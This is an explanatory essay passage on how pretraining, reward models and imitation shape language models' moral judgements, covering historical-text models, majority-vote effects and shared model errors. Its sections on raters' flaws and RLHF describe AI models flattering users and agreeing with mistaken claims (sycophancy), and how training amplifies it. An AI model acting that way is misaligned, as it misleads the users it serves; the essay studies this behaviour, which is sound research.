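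The researchers also found that, among matching documents with a web address, 97% of those for English answers were in English and 89% of those for Chinese answers were in Chinese. They infer that similar moral reasoning can emerge from different training text. But a search for exact wording will mostly find documents in the language of the answer, whatever text the model learned from. If OLMo had learned how to judge lying from English websites and expressed those judgements in Chinese, the search would still have returned Chinese pages. The search therefore cannot rule out that English text shaped the judgements in every language.

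To find out whether English text affects a model's verdicts in Chinese, researchers would have to change the training text. They could train two copies of a small model, remove English discussions of a particular practice from one copy's data, and compare the two copies' Chinese verdicts on that practice.

### "Freedom" and "love"

Researchers have not run that experiment, but they have compared models that had different pretraining and identical later training. The comparison uses a method from *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), in which ten reward models scored every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and about 256,000 for models built on Google's Gemma 2.

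Developers make a reward model by training an existing language model on people's choices between pairs of answers. Its scores also depend on which language model they started with. One developer used the same data to train two reward models, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama-based model to variations of "Freedom". Across ten reward models, the choice of underlying model accounted for just over a quarter of the differences in how they ranked tokens.

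Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether this was part of a wider pattern. They used words that psychologists associate with either agency, which concerns individual goals and abilities ("success", "skills"), or communion, which concerns relationships ("friends", "family"). They asked the ten models 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing ever and half about the worst. When asked about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. These differences reversed when the models were asked about the worst thing.

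The reversal matters because the earlier study had found that reward models tend to overvalue common words. If "freedom" were just more familiar to Llama, Llama-based models should have ranked it higher as both the best and the worst thing. A second word list, covering five moral concerns, gave less clear results. Compared with Llama-based models, Gemma-based models ranked words about care higher as the best thing and lower as the worst. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the difference between the two families went in the same direction for both questions, so it may reflect how familiar the words were to the models rather than how good the models judged them to be.

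The difference in agency and communion was moderate, with a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, so the two groups' averages differed by about 0.4 times the typical spread within a group. If both groups followed a bell curve, a random member of the higher group would score higher than a random member of the lower one about 61% of the time. The two families also had much in common. On average, the top ten answers from Llama-based models included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while those from Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words.

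### Tracing the difference to pretraining

Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the language models underlying the reward models. For small versions of Llama and Gemma, both before and after post-training, they ranked 82 nouns by the probability each model assigned them as answers. The base versions already differed in the same way, so the difference arose before training on human ratings.

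They then looked for the words on which the two families differed most. Simply comparing log-probabilities gives too much weight to tokens that neither model would ever produce. So for a token with probability p in Gemma and q in Llama, they calculated

score = ½(p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

If Gemma gives a word a probability of 0.1 and Llama gives it 0.5, the difference in logs is 1.6, and the score is the average probability times that difference, 0.3 × 1.6 = 0.48. If Gemma gives a meaningless token a probability of one in a billion and Llama gives it one in a million, the difference in logs is 6.9, but the score is only about 0.000003. In the comparison of the small post-trained models, "Freedom" had the highest score of any token, at 0.50. Apart from a formatting symbol, "Love" had the lowest, at −0.39. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, which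 ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size.

To see how long the difference lasts, the researchers built their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 human preferences, the gap narrowed early in training, then levelled off about a third of the way through without closing. Further experiments showed that the source of the preferences made little difference, but that it took about 100,000 or more to largely overcome the gap between Llama and Gemma. Reward models built on Qwen favoured communion even more than those built on Gemma, and still differed from both other families after 100,000 preferences. A large gap also remained between two published reward models trained on more than 630,000 preferences, although their developer had used a method that preserves more of the original language model.

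These results show that a reward model's scores depend partly on pretraining, not only on human ratings. They don't establish that Llama's training text contained more about freedom than Gemma's, because Christian and colleagues traced the difference to the base models' probabilities, not to particular documents, and the two model families also differ in design. Separating the effects of text and design would require training the same network on two different mixtures of text.

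The findings also count against a strong version of the natural-abstraction argument, in which more capable learners should agree more closely about what is good. The larger models differed more. But naming the greatest thing ever is not much of a moral judgement, since two people could agree about every case of theft, cruelty and betrayal and still name different things.

### Models trained only on old text

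Models trained only on historical text offer the cleanest test, because modern English websites cannot have shaped their pretraining. Several now exist.

| Model | Training text | Size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Ranke-4B | Several versions, ending between 1913 and 1946 | 4 billion |
| TypewriterLM | English, 1700–1913 | 7.24 billion |
| talkie-1930 | English, before about 1930 | 13 billion |
| Wieszcz-XIX | Polish, 1800–1918 | Up to 349 million |

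If models copy the judgements in their training text, models trained on historical text should approve of things that most people now condemn, and vice versa. Researchers' reports so far are consistent with this, but they are mostly general statements and examples. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, in *History LLMs*, say that models like their Ranke-4B reproduce the normative judgements of their period more reliably, but give no figures. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, warns that his Polish models reproduce the prejudices of their time, including antisemitic statements. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tested TypewriterLM's knowledge, reasoning and ability to follow instructions, but not its moral verdicts.

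*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) comes closer to a measurement. People try to predict how talkie-1930 will complete 12 moral questions and what reason it will give. The researchers chose the questions from about 420 candidate wordings, looking for ones that would make sense in 1930 and still matter today. They sampled the model's answers repeatedly, then selected ones that were coherent, concise and possible for a participant to guess. This is reasonable for a guessing task, but the selected answers show only that the model can give them, not how often it does.

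### Why old models are hard to interpret

Training data meant to contain only old text may include modern text. Luo and colleagues report that talkie-1930 correctly identified who was American president in 1936. They traced their own model TypewriterLM's knowledge of the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a periodical that began before 1913. The library had catalogued its later volumes under the date of the first. Such leaks were rare in TypewriterLM, whose versions showed knowledge of at most 0.6% of the later events in the test.

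Leaked values are harder to detect than leaked facts, as Luo and colleagues point out. If a model meant to be trained only on text up to 1913 describes an event from 1964, later text has leaked into its training data. But if it says that women should be allowed to vote, it may have learned this from a later journal with the wrong date or from a suffragist writing in 1905.

Even without leaks, the cutoff date of the training text doesn't determine which period's values a model expresses. A historian who tested talkie-1930 for the newsletter *Res Obscura* asked it 100 times what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* suggests that post-training explains some of this, because the developers used etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides to teach the model to converse. Its manners may therefore be more Victorian than the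 base model's. The developers also used feedback from a modern AI, which could have made its judgements more modern. TypewriterLM's developers tried to avoid this modern influence by taking almost all the wording of the answers in their post-training data from old documents. They also released the base model.

Old books are also a poor sample of what people thought. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's training text comes from books in Harvard's library collections. When the historian asked talkie-1930 about itself, it usually described an educated man, often living in London. A model like this may have learned what such men published about strikes but not what the strikers thought. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark for models that represent the past, argues more generally that a model of old texts may not be a model of how their writers thought.

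The models' limited ability is a further problem. In the test of historical knowledge, the best version of TypewriterLM identified and correctly dated only about 6% of the events before its cut-off, and talkie-1930 did so for 35%. If one of these models fails to condemn a fraud, it may not have understood how the fraud worked.

### How researchers could measure old verdicts

A good test would use base models that differ only in when their training text ends, as the versions of Ranke-4B are meant to. Researchers would write short cases about practices on which printed opinion changed during the period and others on which it didn't, and record the probability each model assigns to "wrong". Historians who had not seen the results would use documents left out of the training data to estimate how often writers of the time condemned each practice. If models learn their verdicts from the text, the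 probabilities should change only where printed opinion changed, and in the same direction.

That result would show that the verdicts came from the period's writers, but not whether the model had learned their phrases or their reasons. Models trained only on old text are unusually well suited to testing which of these they learned, because many familiar test cases did not exist when that text was written. Training text that ends in 1913 cannot include ETHICS, the posts on "Am I the Asshole?" or the philosophical literature on runaway trolleys.

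Researchers could also describe a modern wrong in words that appear in the model's training text. For example, a clerk might secretly use a machine to read the private messages his colleagues send one another by wire, and use what he learns to get one of them dismissed. In a second version, his colleagues have asked him to read the messages to look for a fault in the wire, and he tells nobody what they say. By 1913 people had written a great deal about opening letters, breaking confidences and ruining rivals, but nothing about reading a colleague's e-mail. If the model gives "wrong" a much higher probability in the first version than in the second, and the same pattern holds across many invented cases with different wording, it has learned some of its period's reasons for judging acts wrong and can apply them to situations that the writers of its training text never saw.

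## Whether a model can judge better than the people it learned from

A model trained to imitate people can outperform all of them, at least in chess. This may seem surprising, because the model's loss is lowest when it predicts people's mistakes as often as they make them. The same is true of a model that has learned people's reasons for calling acts wrong. The explanation for the chess result suggests where such a model's judgements of good and bad could improve on ours.

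### A chess model that beat its teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three small language models on records of games from Lichess, a free chess website. Each model was trained only to predict the next character of a record, without being shown a board or taught the rules. The models' training games came only from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. By the usual formula, a player rated 1500 can expect to score about 95% of the points against one rated 1000.

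The researchers rated the models by having them play a chess program of known strength. When the models nearly always chose the move they assigned the highest probability, those with caps of 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500. The model with a cap of 1500 did not play above its cap.

The two successes are possible because weak players blunder in different ways. Suppose ten players face the same position. Four play the best move, which traps the enemy queen with a rook, and the other six make six different mistakes. The best move is still the most common one, so a model that picks the most common move will find it even though most of the players missed it.

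Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because its data was less varied. In positions common enough to compare, players' moves varied most in the games capped at 1000 and least in those capped at 1500. The researchers suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random errors. Stronger players may tend to miss the same things. This explanation is plausible, but skill and variety changed together in the games, so the experiment cannot fully separate their effects.

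### How imitation becomes a vote

A setting called temperature, τ, controls how a program picks among a model's possible next tokens. The chance of picking an option with probability p is proportional to p^(1/τ). At τ = 1, the program picks each option as often as the model predicts it. At τ = 0.25, the exponent is 4, so the larger share of a 60/40 split becomes

0.6⁴ / (0.6⁴ + 0.4⁴) = 0.1296 / 0.1552 ≈ 0.84

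and the split is now about 84/16. At τ = 0.1, it is about 98/2. As the temperature approaches zero, the result approaches a majority vote among the people who wrote the training text.

Zhang and colleagues prove that without this step (that is, at τ = 1), a model cannot score higher than its best source if it imitates its sources perfectly and each source is equally likely to have written about any given case. The model's expected score is then the average of its sources' scores, which cannot exceed the highest of them.

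A vote, however, can be more accurate than every voter. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

With 101 such judges, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

In chess, the benefit came mostly from a small number of positions. For the model capped at 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to nearly 0 raised the share of moves that matched a strong program's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Its estimated chance of winning rose by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions, presumably those where a blunder would have greatly reduced that chance. Zhang and colleagues stress that they have shown only that lowering the temperature removes errors. Their results are not evidence that a model can find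 solutions no human expert could devise.

### Errors that people share

Voting makes judgements less accurate when most people are wrong. If a shared prejudice means that each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of three judges is right 0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 35.2% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is right about 2% of the time. Lowering a model's temperature has the same effect, and can turn a mistake made by 60% of writers into one the model makes 84% of the time.

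Most sets of questions include some that people tend to get right and some that they tend to get wrong. Suppose each judge is right 65% of the time on four-fifths of the questions, and a prejudice lowers this to 40% on the rest. Each judge is still right 60% of the time overall, since 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.60. But a theorem in *Odds Law* (2026) implies that as more judges join, the majority's error rate approaches the share of questions on which a typical judge does worse than chance. That share is 20% here, so the majority of a very large crowd would be right only about 80% of the time.

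Asking several models instead of several people helps less than one might hope, because models also make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. He counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The average correlation φ between two models' errors was 0.391. To estimate how many independent votes a panel of k judges is worth, he used the formula

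k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. If the errors had been independent, the panel should have been right about 94% of the time.

Some of those shared errors may have been cases where the 100 people were mistaken, but models also share errors on questions of law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Asking one model repeatedly is even less useful. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), a model's errors on repeated attempts were almost perfectly correlated, so taking the majority of three answers barely helped.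 If nine leading models agree that some practice is wrong, their agreement may be little stronger as evidence than the agreement of two.

### Learning from the right people

A model can also outperform its sources by learning which of them are reliable on which subjects. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this "skill selection" and use "skill denoising" for the cancelling of errors. Suppose a lawyer correctly answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of cooking questions, and a cook correctly answers 30% and 90%. On an equal mix of the two subjects, each is right 60% of the time. If the lawyer writes 80% of the text about law and the cook writes 80% of the text about cooking, a model that simply imitates the text is right 78% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3). The earlier proof does not rule this out, because it depends on the assumption that both are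 equally likely to write about any question.

For two writers, a and b, Abreu and colleagues show that a model can beat both this way only if, averaged over the test questions,

(r_a − r_b) × (g_a − g_b) > 0

where r is how well a writer answers a question and g is the share of the text about it that this writer produced. In other words, people have to write more about what they understand better. In the example, the average is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

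They tested these routes by inventing a network of facts about fictional people and places, simulating experts who each knew part of it, and fine-tuning GPT-2 on what the experts wrote. When each expert was right about 20% of the facts and their errors were independent, a model trained on 100 experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at low temperature. In another test, each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts but wrote mostly about those. With enough experts, the model was almost perfectly accurate.

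The third route is skill generalisation, in which a model combines knowledge that is spread across different sources. One expert might know where a woman was born and another might know who governs that town, but neither could name the governor of her birthplace. A Llama model with a billion parameters answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. When it could first write down the intermediate fact, it answered more than 60% correctly.

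All three routes could improve a model's evaluations. The model could ignore one reviewer's bad mood, or rely on joiners when judging a chair's joints. It could also combine a pharmacist's knowledge that a dose is dangerous with other people's view that advertisers should not hide dangers, and so condemn an advertisement that hides the danger of that dose, even if nobody in its training text had both the knowledge of chemistry and the occasion to do so. The taxonomy does not cover discoveries that cannot be pieced together from what the sources knew.

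### Judging quality against outcomes

Researchers can compare a model's judgements with both human judgements and the actual outcome when quality can be checked independently, as it can for proofs, computer programs and experiments.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether a language model could predict which of two AI research ideas, such as two ways of getting round a model's safeguards, had worked better in published experiments. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier comparisons and let it consult older papers. On 45 pairs of ideas about language models, this system was right 64.4% of the time, while the majority verdict of five experts was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. Ideas with impressive mathematics that turned out not to work often misled the experts but not the system.

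Forty-five pairs is a small sample, and the difference amounts to seven pairs. But the system was also right on 77% of the full set of 1,585 pairs, and on 63.6% of 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas. This is good evidence that a model can judge research ideas better than experts do. However, the system learned from which ideas worked rather than from reviewers' predictions, so its success isn't evidence that a model can outdo experts by imitating them.

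Before this fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 answered correctly about 52% of the time. That may understate its ability, since the researchers counted an answer as wrong if it changed when they swapped the order of the two ideas. GPT-3.5 reached only 53.7% after fine-tuning on the same outcomes, so earlier training also mattered.

Models without such fine-tuning have done less well at similar tasks. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), people and GPT-4o were given the same evidence and asked yes-or-no questions about whether particular advances in AI would happen. People answered 73.0% correctly, and GPT-4o answered 52.5% correctly. GPT-4o is an old model, and some participants may have half-remembered the events, although the researchers told them to skip any they recognised. More recently, in *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six leading models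 propose experiments and rank them before anyone ran them. The experiments they ranked first were not clearly better than the ones they had proposed first.

When a model is predicting a human verdict, it can beat individual experts without learning anything about quality beyond what people think of it. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, fine-tuned models to predict, from a short description of a study, which of four tiers of journal had published it. On 120 management studies, the best fine-tuned model was right 59.2% of the time, compared with 41.6% for the majority verdict of journal editors and board members and an average of 31.1% for 11 leading models without the fine-tuning.

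Each description had only about three ratings from editors and board members. But junior researchers supplied about 21 ratings for each description, and their majority was right only 40.8% of the time, so more votes evidently did little to cancel the raters' errors. The fine-tuned model had learned from thousands of past publication decisions and could predict the profession's collective decisions better than its members could. Gong and colleagues call a journal's tier a proxy for how a field evaluates work, not a measure of true quality, so their result supports the human-judgement hypothesis more than the goodness hypothesis.

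### Copying and enlarging raters' flaws

Post-training often relies on raters' opinions even where an outside check exists, and models learn the raters' weaknesses along with their standards. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied reward models' preferences for length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. In a sample of the reward models' training data, raters had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two answers contained any. The researchers then wrote pairs of answers that differed mainly in how much jargon they contained and showed them to new raters. The reward models disagreed with the majority of these raters on more than half of the pairs.

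When ordinary assistants were tested as judges, they preferred the more flattering version of an answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people in the same tests liked lists too. The reward models had copied that preference at about the same strength, while exaggerating a preference for jargon.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how training can enlarge a small bias. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user who is mistaken. Suppose raters prefer the answer that agrees with the mistake 55% of the time. A standard reward model assumes that the probability of preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is

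1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards. To match the raters, it has to give the agreeing answer a reward that is higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. In an idealised version of reinforcement learning, training then multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.2β), where β measures how strongly training favours reward. If the model agreed half the time at first, it agrees about 73% of the time when β = 5 and 88% when β = 10.

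This works much like lowering the temperature. It removes occasional errors, but it also strengthens any preference that most raters share. Shapira and colleagues tested this prediction on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. On 30–40% of these questions, reward models gave answers that agreed with the user a higher average reward than correct answers. Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers made a model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others.

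Replacing human raters with a model does not necessarily remove biases such as sycophancy. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the model Gemma chose between answers while following Anthropic's written principles for its Claude models, which explicitly discourage sycophancy. A reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still rewarded sycophancy. The researchers could reduce the problem by penalising sycophancy, because they had made it a separate part of the score, but a bias that nobody has thought to include is harder to remove.

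### Moral errors that a whole society shares

Some moral errors are mistakes in applying a society's standards. A person may misread what happened, judge in a hurry or go easy on a friend. Different people will err in different directions, so a model that gives the most common verdict could cancel out many of these errors. It could then apply its society's standards more reliably than most people do, though they would still be that society's standards.

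Prejudice does not cancel out in this way. In the earlier deathbed lie example, 70% of writers condemned the lie. At a temperature of 0.25, a model would condemn it about 97% of the time, which is an improvement only if the 70% are right. In chess, Zhang and colleagues could tell that low temperature helped because the models played better against a program of known strength. Morality has no agreed equivalent, so deciding whether the majority is right about a moral question requires another moral judgement.

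Training on text from many societies might help if those societies' prejudices differ enough to offset one another. But most training text is in English, and some errors have been very widespread. Societies in many parts of the world accepted slavery for centuries. A model that adopted the majority view in their writings would probably accept it too, as would a model trained only on text from such a period.

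Skill selection could also fail for morality, because the people who best understand a wrong are not always the ones who write about it. Several states in the American South banned teaching enslaved people to read and write, while slaveholders published a great deal in defence of slavery. In Abreu and colleagues' terms, the group that wrote more of the text had the worse answers, so the product (r_a − r_b) × (g_a − g_b) was negative. A developer could give more weight to the testimony of people who had been enslaved, but would first have to decide that they were the better judges.

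### What consistency and argument can expose

People have found errors that nearly everyone around them shared, often by showing that a common practice conflicted with principles its defenders already held. For example, a seafaring society might condemn pirates for seizing and selling its sailors, but buy captives itself. A model that had learned both attitudes could look for a difference that justified condemning one practice and accepting the other, and find none that the society would accept in any other case. Davidad's thesis that models "correct" human concepts depends on their being able to do something like this.

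In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced the search for consistent labels, each predictable from the others, that Alizadeh and colleagues later applied to moral cases. They used it to have a base model label which of two answers was more helpful and harmless, then fine-tuned the model on its own labels. The fine-tuned model agreed with the majority of four people more often than a model fine-tuned on individual crowd workers' labels did. Consistency had helped to remove individual raters' errors, but this test could not detect errors that all four people shared.

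In another of their tests, the task was to tell which of two blog posts was written by a man and which by a woman. The correct answers came from the bloggers' descriptions of themselves rather than from raters. Five people were right about 60% of the time, and the base model, after fine-tuning on its own consistent labels, was right about 80% of the time. The model could beat human judges because its training text contained direct evidence of how men and women write, as well as people's guesses about it.

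Training text also contains evidence about conduct that is separate from people's judgements of it. Writers who call a practice harmless may still describe the injuries, debts and grief that follow it. A model could learn that these resemble the effects of practices the same writers call cruel, and so identify a mistake that all of them made. This would work better for factual errors, such as the belief that captives do not mind being parted from their children, than for the belief that the captives' grief does not matter.

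A search for consistency can also settle on the wrong concept. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing, because it had no information about this arbitrary preference. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found that no technique they tried was reliable when another feature of the data was more prominent than truth, or when some of the questions had no well-defined answer. Both problems seem likely with moral questions. If most writers in a society give foreigners' interests less weight, labels that consistently do the same will be easy to predict from one another, and the method may select them.

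Consistency does not determine which belief should change, as in the earlier example of doctors who hid fatal diagnoses. The seafaring society could stop buying captives or stop condemning the pirates, and choosing takes a judgement about what matters as well as logic.

A model could instead present the conflict to people as an argument and let them decide which belief to give up. They could check each step, including whether the captives differ from the sailors in some relevant way. However, people who share a prejudice may reject a sound argument against it, and developers may use their ratings to train the next model. If they reward agreement, as the raters in the sycophancy example did, training will make that model less likely to raise such arguments.
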